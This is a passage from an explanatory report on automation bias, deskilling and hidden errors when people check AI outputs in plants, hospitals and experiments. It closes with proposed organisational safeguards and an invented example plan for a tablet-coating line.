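| Three months before the AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |

At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients, 39 more than they did. The drop of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

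The main objection is that the researchers did not randomise the comparison between the two periods. According to the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the patients, the season or other conditions at the centres may have differed. Differences between patients matter because the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in those aged 60 or over as in younger ones, according to the HMP Global Learning Network. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found 31% lower odds after the centres introduced AI, but they couldn't adjust for differences that nobody had recorded.

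There is also no ground truth for how many patients had adenomas, and the detection rate counts only those in whom doctors found them. If fewer of the later patients had adenomas, the rate would have fallen even if the doctors had searched just as well as before.

Even if the AI did cause the drop, the doctors may have kept their skill but searched less actively when the AI was off, because they had grown used to a system that points things out. Three months is a short time in which to forget what an adenoma looks like, and Budzyń and colleagues write of an effect on the doctors' "behaviour". A changed habit might return to normal after a few days without AI, while a lost skill would need retraining.

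Other colonoscopy research is more encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of only six doctors, found that trainees who had learned with AI later did better on quality measures when they worked independently. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes a study by Okumura and colleagues as "a reassuring signal". AI could plausibly help beginners and harm experts, since a mark around a faint growth can teach beginners to notice what they would have overlooked, while experts may only learn to wait for the mark. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of skill loss from medical AI in just one study, the Polish one.

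### How process-control skills fade

Long before AI, operators in process plants seldom got to practise some tasks. Staff at a refinery that runs for years without a pause rarely get to start it up, and a start-up is one of their more dangerous tasks.

The work psychologist Annette Kluge has run experiments on how process-control skills fade without practice. People who stop doing a task generally get worse at it over time, and occasional refreshers slow the loss.

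People lose skills they don't practise, even where no AI is involved. Whether AI causes the same loss depends on how much of the task it leaves them to do. An inspector who looks at every vial alongside a camera system still gets some practice, but one who sees only the vials the system rejects gets no practice at finding cracks in vials that look sound. Similarly, in the Berlin simulation, only the students whose aid carried out the repairs for them became slightly worse at manual control.

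No study from 2026 appears to have measured skill loss from AI among plant operators, maintenance technicians or factory inspectors. Such a study would have to test the same people without AI twice, once before the system was introduced and again some months later. To rule out other causes, it would also need a comparison group that kept working without AI, which the Polish study lacked. Correct answers would be easier to establish than in medicine, because a company can mix vials with known defects into a test batch.

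### Why the loss shows only when the AI fails

While the AI works well, it finds most defects by itself, and a person's loss of skill hardly changes the overall result. The vial example from the beginning, with 500 defective vials in a batch of 100,000, shows how small the change can be. Suppose that an inspector who used to catch 80% of defects now catches only 60%, and that these rates also apply to the defects that the AI misses. The table shows how many defective vials get through:

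| | Inspector in practice (80%) | Inspector out of practice (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI works as tested and misses 5% | 5 | 10 |
| AI has drifted and misses 15% | 15 | 30 |
| AI is switched off | 100 | 200 |

The inspector now misses twice as many defects as before, but when the AI works as tested, the share of defects the two catch together falls only from 99% to 98%. The company would have trouble noticing this decline, because re-examining 1,000 accepted vials would most likely reveal no defective ones either before or after it. When the camera breaks down and the inspector has to work alone, the same loss of skill lets 100 more defective vials through in one batch.

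An unpractised inspector with the AI misses far fewer defective vials than a practised one did alone, so the company may rightly believe that inspection has improved. But the improvement depends on the AI, and the company may still be counting on the inspector as a backup.

The researchers in Poland could see a drop in performance only because the trial required some colonoscopies without AI. A plant that runs its AI on every batch has no such figures unless it schedules practice without AI and records the results. If the plant discovers the loss of skill during a breakdown, it may not be able to rebuild that skill quickly, particularly if the most skilled people have left. Ford, for example, spent three years assembling its 350 veterans.

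## How the cases compare and why errors stay hidden

While an AI system works well, a plant may not notice that its inspectors have lost skill. Most of the errors in the other real-world cases also stayed hidden for a long time.

| Case | What the aid advised on | What went wrong | Who could have caught it | When the truth came out | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anacortes refinery | Which vessels to inspect for hydrogen damage | Omission: nobody inspected a damaged exchanger | Reviewers, if they had asked for measured temperatures | At the rupture, 20 years after the 1990 review | Over-reliance and missing oversight |
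| Berlin simulation | Which part had failed | Commission: students ordered the wrong repair | The student, with a few clicks | About a minute later | Over-reliance |
| Kim's language models | Which fault a simulated plant had | Mostly, the models ignored a correct diagnosis | A technician who saw both answers and looked into the conflict | Known in advance | Under-reliance |
| Siemens workers with only a score | Which circuit boards were defective | Mostly, workers overruled correct verdicts | A second inspector | Known in advance | Under-reliance |
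| Purolea | What a drug maker has to document | Omission: no process validation | A competent quality unit | At an FDA inspection | Missing oversight and over-reliance |
| European packaging site | How risky each deviation was | Commission: staff approved ratings that were too low | Anyone who counted the ratings by site | At a periodic review | Over-reliance |
| A-Lab | What each sample contained | Commission: researchers reported compounds that their data did not support | A chemist who compared the X-ray patterns | Critics objected soon after publication; the correction took over two years | Over-reliance |
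| Ford | Whether designs and parts were good enough | Not published | Experienced engineers | Over several years | Over-reliance, by the executives' own account |

The formaldehyde and Procter & Gamble experiments are not in the table because the researchers did not plant any wrong advice.

Both cases of under-reliance come from experiments, where researchers compare every decision with the right answer. When plant staff reject good advice, they usually lose a benefit that nobody measures. No explosion or violation prompts an investigation, so under-reliance is probably more common in practice than the table suggests.

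The faults also overlap. In its letter to Purolea, FDA cited the lack of review but also used the word "overreliance". The table is a biased sample because it can include only errors that somebody found, so it can't show how common such errors are or how long they typically last.

### Only flagged items get a second look

Suppose a camera checks 100,000 vials and rejects 500. An inspector re-examines the rejected vials and confirms that 480 are defective. The plant can then state in its monthly report that 96% of rejections were correct. If the software counts every accepted vial as a correct decision, the plant can also report an overall accuracy of 99.98%.

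Nobody has re-examined the 99,500 accepted vials, so the number of missed defects is unknown. The detection rate depends on that number:

detection rate = 480 ÷ (480 + defective vials missed)

| Defective vials missed | True detection rate | Rejections confirmed | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96% | 96% | 99.98% |
| 120 | 80% | 96% | 99.98% |
| 480 | 50% | 96% | 99.98% |

The report looks equally good in all three rows. Even true accuracy, which counts missed vials as errors, would fall only from 99.96% in the first row to 99.50% in the last, because nearly all vials are good.

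A small check of accepted vials doesn't establish the detection rate either. If an inspector re-examines 1,000 of them at random and finds no defects, the batch could still contain up to about 300 defective vials, at 95% confidence, and the detection rate could be as low as 62%.

Drift can make the report look even better, because a camera that starts to miss cracks rejects fewer vials. The manager may then conclude that the filling line has improved.

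Parts of a single image can also go unexamined. Ziadeh and Knoche note that searching through images or text is tiring, and that tired people may look only at what the AI has highlighted. At Anacortes the unexamined group was the equipment below the curve, and in recipe research it is the mixtures that the model ranks low.

### The second checker sees the AI's answer

Survey researchers have studied a similar problem, which they call dependent verification. One person assigns a code to a written answer, and a second person reviews it, starting from the first person's decision. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to people who review AI suggestions. Reviewers want to save effort, use mental shortcuts and may trust the source. They also expect a system's output to follow some logic, so they may assume there is a reason for an odd answer.

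Companies sometimes use agreement between reviewers as a sign of quality. Beck and colleagues warn that this can overstate quality when all the reviewers have seen the same AI suggestion. An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that a camera passes 100 defective vials and two inspectors look at each one, with these results:

| | Inspectors don't see the verdict | Inspectors see "pass" |
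|---|---|---|
| Each inspector catches | 80 | 5 |
| Vials on which they agree | 68 | About 90 |
| Vials that at least one of them catches | 96 | About 10 |

The inspectors who see the verdict agree more often because both usually miss the defect. The calculation assumes that the inspectors don't influence each other, apart from seeing the same verdict.

The second checker may also be another AI system. At A-Lab, the program that checked the neural network's answer started from that answer. A drug company might use one product to draft a procedure and another to review it without knowing that both run on the same language model. Bengio and colleagues warn that a fault in one widely used model can spread to every application that depends on it, and that even models from different developers may share weaknesses.

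### The truth arrives late or never

If an AI model suggests a new stabiliser that makes a medicine lose strength after 12 months in storage, tests on the day of release can't detect the problem. A factory that makes four batches a week would produce about 200 more before the first one shows it. Until then, the formulation team has no reason to doubt the model.

When the failure appears, its cause may be hard to trace. By then the company may have changed a supplier, a filter and the software, and the people who approved the recipe may have left. According to Rogelberg, recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024, and it still expected more than $1 billion in warranty and material costs in 2026. No one can tell from such totals which earlier decisions relied on AI.

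Errors sometimes stay hidden because the evidence is used up or destroyed. A patient may use up a tube of weak cream and blame the illness when the cream doesn't help. A factory that destroys rejected vials without examining them never learns how many were good. Purolea released its products without testing them for microbes, so nobody can now establish whether the tubes that customers have already emptied were contaminated.

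### Accepted outputs become training data

Companies often retrain a camera model on images from their own production line. The process can turn an old mistake into a standard for the next model:

1. The model passes a vial with a hairline crack.
2. An inspector accepts the verdict.
3. The software stores the image as "good, confirmed by a person".
4. Engineers train the next model on the stored images, and it learns that hairline cracks are acceptable.
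5. They test the new model on other stored images, which contain the same mistake.

The last step hides the error. Suppose that the test images include 500 defective vials, but the archive lists 100 of them, all with hairline cracks, as good. Engineers compare two new models:

| | Model A misses all the hairline cracks | Model B finds every defect |
|---|---|---|
| True detection rate | 80% | 100% |
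| Detection rate according to the archive | 100% | 100% |
| False alarms according to the archive | 0 | 100 |

Going by the archive, the engineers would choose model A. Model B's 100 extra finds count against it as false alarms.

Models that learn only from good items, like the one at Siemens, are especially exposed to this problem. If inspectors accept a defective board and engineers add its photograph to the training set, the model learns to treat the defect as normal. Wrong corrections can also do harm. If an inspector rejects good vials because of a harmless reflection, the next model learns to do the same.

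Beck and colleagues describe this cycle as a risk but did not train a second model to measure it. The damage would depend on how many mistakes get through and whether they are of the same kind. Random mistakes partly cancel out in a large training set, but mistakes that people copy from an AI tend to follow a pattern, which a new model can learn.

### What it takes to find out

Ground truth is easiest to obtain in visual inspection. At Siemens, each worker judged 28 boards with known defects in 35 minutes, and a factory could repeat such a test every month. A plant that doesn't know the detection rate of its camera inspection could usually find out but hasn't checked.

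Maintenance departments have far fewer cases to learn from. A plant with 20 large compressors, each failing once in five years on average, would have four failures a year. It would need seven years to see 28 failures, the number of defects a Siemens worker saw in one session. If a prediction tool gave a warning before all four failures in its first year, its true detection rate could still be as low as 47%, at 95% confidence. If it gave a warning before all 20 failures in five years, that lower limit would rise to 86%, but the plant might have replaced the compressors and the model by then.

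Acting on a warning also removes some of the evidence of whether it was correct. If technicians replace a bearing and the compressor keeps running, the warning may have prevented a failure or may have been false. They can examine the old bearing, but they can't tell from moderate wear whether it would have lasted another year. Opening apparently healthy machines to look for missed faults takes up production time, and reassembling them can introduce new faults.

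A formulator may discover a wrong hardness prediction the same day, but it can take months or years to discover a wrong shelf-life prediction.

Documents differ from the other cases because no instrument can test whether a procedure is complete. The requirements to check it against are in the regulations, which are free to read. Purolea's owner could have learned about process validation from FDA's website at any time.

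### Is over-reliance a general problem?

People in many fields sometimes accept automated advice they should have rejected, though how often varies widely. When the AI is better than the person at the task, rejecting correct advice can do more harm than accepting wrong advice.

Bengio and colleagues argue that the problem is general. They cite automation bias in aviation, monitoring tasks and medical diagnosis, and report growing evidence from work with generative AI. In one study they describe, people wrote with the help of a chatbot, and both the opinions in their text and their own opinions shifted towards those the chatbot suggested.

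They also cite an experiment by Beck and colleagues with 2,784 people, which supports the claim less than it first appears to. Participants recruited online judged whether an AI had correctly picked out a greenhouse gas emissions figure from each of ten tables in company reports. The researchers had written the AI's suggestions themselves to control the errors. Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the right one.

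As the researchers had predicted, people who had to type a correction rejected fewer suggestions and accepted more wrong figures. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy was no lower, at 68% compared with 66% for the others. A further analysis that controlled for age, sex and other factors found no clear difference. The researchers call the tendency to avoid work "weak".

Some of the wrong figures probably got through because people didn't understand the task. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those they needed to know the accounting rules to spot. Everyone saw a suggestion from the supposed AI, so the experiment can't show how many of these errors people would have made without one.

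Participants with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics. But these views weren't randomly assigned, and the researchers had measured them for fewer than half of the participants. Neither a bonus for the most accurate tenth nor three wrong suggestions at the start made a difference. By contrast, one early failure of the aid made the Berlin students much more careful, perhaps because they found out that it had been wrong.

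Ziadeh and Knoche give a reason to doubt that results from online participants apply to a plant. Nine of the studies they reviewed found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who are paid per task and have little reason to be careful. Evidence of bias was much weaker in studies where experts did a task from their own job, and all four studies that found no bias were of this type.

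These counts are rough, since the list of nine includes one study twice and the breakdown by type adds up to ten. Studies with experts also tend to be small, so they can miss a real effect. Experts on familiar tasks may well be less prone to automation bias, but *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that they are not immune.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate. An answer counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one type of DNA test.

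In 38 of the 560 judgements made with AI, or about 7%, a pathologist who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In 29 others, a pathologist corrected a wrong answer after seeing correct advice. By this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good, but the pathologists' estimates became more accurate overall, with the average error falling from about 14 percentage points to 12. The researchers concluded that automation bias was not the main bias, because the pathologists were reluctant to accept any advice, right or wrong, that contradicted their first judgement.

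The 7% figure is hard to interpret. It is a share of all judgements, including those where the AI was right, so the rate would be higher among only the cases where the person had been right and the AI was wrong. However, some people might have changed their answer on a second viewing even without the AI. Kim's repeat calls measured this inconsistency, but Rosbach and colleagues had no second round without AI.

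The pathologists also moved only part of the way towards the AI's estimate, on average giving it almost as much weight as their own first estimate. In half of the trials they had only ten seconds. They did not switch to wrong answers more often in these trials, but when they did switch, their estimates were off by 28 points on average instead of 19. More experienced people relied less on the AI, though only two participants had less than five years' experience.

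*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, combining the results of 106 experiments. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

The result depended mainly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Participants would have scored 73% by accepting every AI verdict, so the loss came from overruling the AI when it was right, not from over-reliance. Siemens workers who saw only the AI's score had the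 same problem, as did the radiologists in the companion study, whose balanced accuracy with the score alone was 79.1%, compared with 82.2% for the AI.

Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant, which seems to conflict with the survey by Ziadeh and Knoche. Both could be right if experts accept less wrong advice but also less correct advice, as the pathologists did. The experts' bias would then be weaker, but their combined results with the AI would be no better.

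The experiments varied widely, and all were published before July 2023. AI has since become better than people at many more tasks, so more workplaces now resemble the experiments in which adding a person made the results worse.

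## Organisational measures that keep human judgement effective

Reviewers need more than five seconds per item to check an AI's verdict, and they need more than a summary to check it against. They also need to be able to recognise defects such as hairline cracks, because extra time doesn't help a reviewer who can't. Companies often respond to the risk of AI errors by adding a warning to the training course and a box for the reviewer's signature, but neither changes how the reviewer works.

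Even skilled reviewers sign off mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. A specialist's signature on any of those ratings would have shown only that a specialist had seen it. The size of the drop may not carry over to a plant, because the suggestions were wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, far more often than a plant would tolerate.

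Seven other measures do more, because they change how people work with the AI or show how well they do it. Few researchers seem to have tested these measures in process plants, so most of the evidence comes from airports, hospitals and online experiments.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If the software hides the AI's verdict until inspectors have entered their own, the plant gets an independent check. Managers can also see how often inspectors change their verdicts after seeing the AI's, and whether the changes are for the better.

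In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) compared ways of presenting AI advice to people recruited online, who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photographs of meals. A simulated AI gave correct advice on three quarters of the photographs. Some participants saw its advice and an explanation at once. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the advice.

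When the AI was wrong, participants with a hurdle chose its ingredient 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those without one. Across all the photographs, however, the two groups found the right ingredient about equally often (57% and 56%). *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) notes that the hurdles also made people less likely to accept correct advice. The results for the three hurdles did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show how much deciding first helps by itself.

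*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested how accuracy depends on whether people judge before or after seeing an AI's assessment. In the first experiment, 150 people read witness statements about three defendants and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. In the third case, the AI's assessment contradicted the statements. Of the people who judged before seeing it, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who judged afterwards.

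The people who judged first could revise their answer after seeing the AI's assessment, but only 43% of them ended up right. In the other group, who saw the AI's assessment first and then confirmed or changed it, 34% were right, and this difference could be due to chance. Only 25 of the 150 accepted the AI's wrong assessment, but 67 settled on "medium". In the other two cases, the AI was right and seeing its assessment first helped. Of the group that did so, 63% judged both cases correctly, against 35% of those who judged first.

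Experts may instead rely on AI too little. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 conditions in X-rays of dogs. The eight who had to answer before seeing the AI's answers changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers afterwards, although the AI was more accurate (94% against 90%). On average, they took no longer than colleagues who saw the AI's answers at once, but they found the AI useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% for those colleagues.

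An inspector who looks again can therefore replace a correct judgement with a wrong one or fail to correct a mistake. The plant should keep the first judgement on record and send disagreements to another person or a laboratory test, instead of asking the same inspector to settle them.

Judging every vial first would use up the time the AI saves, so the measure suits a small number of important or doubtful items. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, the AI was wrong on 76 of the 122 questions where it had low confidence, and people who saw its wrong answers tended to adopt them. But hurdles don't work everywhere. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people assessing the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three hurdles failed to reduce the AI's influence.

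### Planting known defects

An inspector who sees one defective vial in 4,000 gets almost no practice at spotting defects, and the rarity itself makes people more likely to miss them. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people find a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do, partly because they look at fewer objects in each image.

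Many airports use threat image projection to counter this. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a real bag, and the screener finds out immediately afterwards whether they caught it. Screeners who miss too many must retrain and pass a test before they can resume work, under an EU regulation that Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) describe in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

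Makers of injectable medicines do something similar outside normal production. Annex 1 of the EU's manufacturing guidelines, which covers sterile products, requires people who inspect by eye to requalify at least once a year with samples from the company's library of defects. These inspectors know they are being tested, so they may try harder and find more defects than they would on an ordinary night shift.

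To measure over-reliance, the plant has to show some of the planted defects with the AI verdict "pass", because an inspector may catch every crack the AI has flagged and still overlook the ones it has passed. These items also let staff experience wrong verdicts, which made the Berlin students more careful. The plant needs more than a handful of planted defects, since even if an inspector finds 48 of 60, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 89%.

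Planted items may also help people find real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues had students look for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, one in ten of which contained a T. Adding 50 displays with a T, and giving feedback after each, helped the students find more of the original Ts without increasing false alarms. The students also searched longer before deciding that there was no T.

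The benefit did not carry over well to targets that looked different. When students looked for both a T and an O, they improved most on the letter that the researchers planted more often. Eye tracking showed that planting drew their gaze towards similar shapes but did not make them inspect more items. A factory that plants only cracks may therefore make its inspectors better at finding cracks but not stray fibres. In a further experiment, the benefit seemed to come from targets appearing more common, not from the feedback alone. One display in six contained a planted T, and planting defects that often would be a heavy burden on a production line.

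Unrealistic items are another weakness. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images from their airport, and 34% of the images showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images of loose items in a tray. Screeners at the airport detected 88% of the projected threats, but they might do worse with a well-hidden real one.

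A defective vial planted by a drug company could reach a patient, a risk that an airport doesn't face. The company can avoid this by inserting digital images of defective vials where people review pictures on a screen, or by using a separate tray of vials that it never sells.

### Testing a random sample of what the AI passed

A planted set contains only the defects that somebody thought of. To find the others, a plant has to re-examine items that the AI accepted, chosen at random. The calculation starts from the chance that the sample contains no defects:

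chance of a clean sample = (1 − share of passed items that are defective)ⁿ

If 1% of the passed items were defective, the probability of finding no defects in a sample of 299 would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. With a higher share of defects, it would be even lower. An inspector who examines 299 passed items and finds no defects can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of all passed items are defective.

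For other limits, the sample has to be about 3 divided by the limit, a rule that Tan (2026) cites in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*. Rare defects need far larger samples:

| To show that fewer than this share are defective | Clean sample needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.025% (one in 4,000) | 11,982 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

In the vial example, about one passed vial in 4,000 was defective while the AI worked as tested. If drift tripled the AI's misses, a sample of 299 passed vials would still contain no defective ones about four times out of five. A single clean sample is therefore weak evidence about defects this rare. Testing 12,000 vials is not feasible if the test uses up the vial, as the moisture test usually does.

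Plants can pool samples from successive batches. However, Tan warns that such a limit applies only to the configuration that produced the items, so the count must restart after a model update. The calculation also assumes that the examiner finds every defect in the sample. If the examiner catches only 80% of defects, the plant needs 373 clean items to show the same 1% limit. Having two people examine the sample separately, without seeing the AI's result, makes missed defects less likely.

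Extra checks on items that the AI almost rejected will turn up more errors per hour, but the plant can't include these checks in the calculation because it did not choose the items at random.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in EU institutions, objects in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that sampling usually finds errors after they have done harm. Its objection concerns decisions such as welfare payments. Factories that work in batches are better placed to prevent harm because they can hold a batch until someone has examined the sample.

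### Scheduled work without the AI

To find out whether staff are losing skill, a plant has to test them without their AI while it still works. An inspector can examine a tray that contains known defects without seeing the camera system's output. An operator can run a batch with the soft sensor's estimate hidden while an engineer watches it on another screen and steps in if necessary. The plant then compares the results with any it recorded for the same people before it introduced the AI.

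The evidence for this measure is indirect and comes mainly from the Polish colonoscopy study and Kluge's research on occasional refreshers. Neither shows whether an operator needs an unaided batch every week or every six months. A plant would have to start with a guess and adjust it based on the results.

The sessions also need ground truth to score inspectors against. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found that people who had worked with a biased AI went on to make the same errors without it. A plant that scored its unaided inspectors by their agreement with the camera would count any inherited errors as correct.

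Inspectors working unaided are slower and let more defects through. The plant can avoid the extra defects by leaving the camera running in the background and rejecting everything that either the inspector or the camera rejects. The greater danger is that managers will cancel the unaided sessions whenever production falls behind.

### Time, authority and accountability

Some errors stay hidden because the people who notice them say nothing, even when they have formal authority to overrule the system. EDPS describes an algorithm that sorted Polish job seekers into three groups from 2014 to 2019. Advisers were allowed to change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients, targets encouraged a high number of notices, and many employees processed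 them without properly reviewing them.

In a plant, anyone who works with the AI should be able to hold a batch, and the quality unit, not the production manager, should decide when to release it. The manager has to schedule enough time for a careful review. Staff also need to know that nobody will penalise them for a hold that turns out to be unnecessary. Such holds are the main drawback of the measure, but if a plant never has any, its staff probably don't believe they can hold a batch without being penalised.

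Accountability can reduce automation bias, depending on what people have to answer for. *Accountability and automation bias* (Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 2000) reports that participants in a simulated flight task made fewer errors of omission and commission when they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. An inspector who has to account for vials per hour has an incentive to check less carefully.

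Financial incentives have had mixed results. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found in an experiment with 180 people that a redesigned incentive scheme significantly reduced over-reliance, but Beck and colleagues found that a bonus for accuracy made no difference.

Accountability can also turn into blame. EDPS notes that after a failure, organisations tend to blame the operator and overlook poor screens, excessive alarms or missing training. Staff who expect this have a reason to follow the AI, because a wrong decision is easier to defend if the system recommended it.

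### Change control and conditions for switching off

Drift stays hidden because the AI's verdicts look the same as before. To catch it, engineers need a list of changes that require them to retest the model before relying on it again. For a camera, the list includes a new product shape or colour, a new supplier, a replaced lamp and a software update. Between changes, they can monitor image brightness and the share of rejected items, checking falls in that share as carefully as rises.

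The plant also has to decide in advance which result will make it switch the model off. Otherwise people will decide while a batch is waiting, when they have a strong incentive to accept the result. Tan gives an example from the analysis of part of an aircraft wing. The engineers had specified beforehand what evidence they needed that the calculation was precise enough. Some of the calculated stresses looked fine, but the results did not pass because that evidence was missing, and the decision was left to an engineer's judgement.

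For a camera, the condition for switching it off could be three or more misses in a weekly test with 60 planted defects. A camera that catches 99% of them would fail about 2% of the time, or about once a year. One that has declined to 90% would fail about 95% of the time. Switching off after a single miss would catch the decline slightly more reliably but would also stop the good camera almost every other week.

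A plant can switch off the camera only if it has another way to inspect or accepts that production will stop. Having another way to inspect means paying for trained inspectors or spare capacity that the plant may rarely use. Without either, managers will be tempted to raise the limit from three misses to five.

### Logging overrides and AI errors

A log can reveal patterns like the one in the risk ratings at the European packaging site. A useful log records the AI's output, the person's own judgement, the final decision, the product, the site and the model version. The correct answer is added later, once the laboratory result is available or the pump has been dismantled. The quality unit can then calculate how often staff follow wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice.

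An override log is easy to misread without knowing whether the system's outputs were correct. The EDPS reports that Spanish police followed the VioGén system, which assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. Agudo and colleagues cite a risk-rating system used in Catalan prisons. Officials disagreed with it only 3.2% of the time, although fewer than one in five of the inmates it rated as high-risk went on to reoffend. Such high agreement is a reason to investigate, but it would also be expected with an accurate system.

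Staff benefit from the log only if they learn how their cases turned out. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the 74 studies in the 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. Researchers had told participants the correct answers as they went along in only ten of those studies.

In studies with such feedback, people and AI together slightly outperformed the better of the two alone (by 0.12 standard deviations), while in studies without it they did slightly worse (by 0.17). The gap was wider where the AI also explained its advice, with the combination doing 0.30 better with feedback and 0.31 worse without. This is a correlation between studies, and much of it is uncertain, because none of the researchers randomly varied the feedback.

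A log can also change the behaviour it records. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied on an AI less when an HR evaluator could see how much they relied on it. To produce the same drop among workers whose reliance the evaluator could not see, the researchers had to overturn 14% of the recommendations those workers had accepted. A plant that uses its log to rank employees may therefore lead them to rely on AI too little instead of too much.

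Requiring people to type a reason each time they override the AI is risky, because Beck and colleagues found that people reject fewer suggestions when rejection takes more work. They should be able to reject a suggestion with one click and explain why at the end of the shift.

### When an override makes things worse

All these measures assume that human judgement adds something. Where the AI is clearly better, letting people overrule it can lower quality. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overrides reduce the number of errors only when:

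AI error rate × share of wrong verdicts corrected > (1 − AI error rate) × share of correct verdicts rejected

If an AI is wrong on 100 of 10,000 items, an inspector who corrects half of those errors but also rejects 3% of the 9,900 correct verdicts removes 50 mistakes and adds 297. To avoid adding more mistakes than they remove, the inspector could reject at most about 0.5% of the correct verdicts. The experienced workers at Siemens who saw only a score rejected 6.5% of them.

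Newer research on generative AI shows the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than either people or AI alone, whichever did better. The second figure is less certain, because only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI by itself. Another limitation is that AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work.

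In an exploratory comparison, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a job. This fits a division of labour in which the camera rejects items automatically, while people audit what it accepts and investigate anything unusual. Inspectors could also reject an item that the camera passed, at worst wasting one good tablet, but could not overrule its rejections.

Such automation requires frequent audits and a quick way to find out whether the AI was right, so it suits sorting tablets far better than choosing a stabiliser or planning inspections of a pressure vessel. In the latter two cases, a plant may not learn for years that the AI was wrong, and it can't conclude from a good test result that the AI's decisions are still better than a person's.

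### A plan for a tablet-coating line

Suppose a plant coats tablets with a film that protects the drug from stomach acid. A rotating drum holds a batch of 400,000 tablets while nozzles spray on the coating and warm air dries it. A soft sensor estimates the film's thickness from infrared readings, and the operator uses the estimate to decide when to stop spraying. A camera system then photographs every tablet and rejects those with cracks or chips. It cannot confidently classify roughly 500 tablets per batch, so inspectors judge these from the photographs. The plant makes ten batches a week. All these figures are invented.

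| Measure | Who | How often | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own judgement first | Coating operator | Every batch | Weighs a sample of tablets and records an estimate of the thickness before opening the sensor's |
| | Inspector | Every batch | Judges the 500 uncertain tablets without seeing the camera's score |
| Planted defects | Quality technician | Weekly | Runs 60 cracked tablets through the camera among 3,000 good ones that the plant never sells |
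| | Quality technician | Weekly | Adds 20 photographs of defective tablets to each inspector's uncertain ones |
| Random sample | Two inspectors, separately | Every batch, before release | Examine 300 tablets that the camera accepted |
| | Laboratory analyst | Every batch, before release | Measures the film on a few tablets and tests others in acid |
| Work without AI | Each operator | Monthly | Coats one batch with the estimate hidden while the process engineer watches it |
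| | Each inspector | Monthly | Searches a tray of 1,000 tablets with 20 known defects |
| Time and authority | Production manager | Every shift | Schedules time for the checks and sets no speed target for them |
| | Any operator or inspector | Whenever in doubt | Holds the batch until the head of quality decides |
| Change control | Process engineer | Daily, and at every change | Checks image brightness and reject rates, and retests the AI after a change |
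| Log | Quality unit | Monthly | Calculates both reliance rates for the sensor, and the camera's errors by type of defect |

If the operator's estimate and the sensor's differ by more than an agreed amount, the laboratory measures the film before the operator ends the batch. This delays perhaps a few batches a month, but the operator can't correct the coating once the tablets are packed. The acid test is the most important safeguard against a sensor error, because a film that is too thin would affect the whole batch and testing a few tablets would reveal it.

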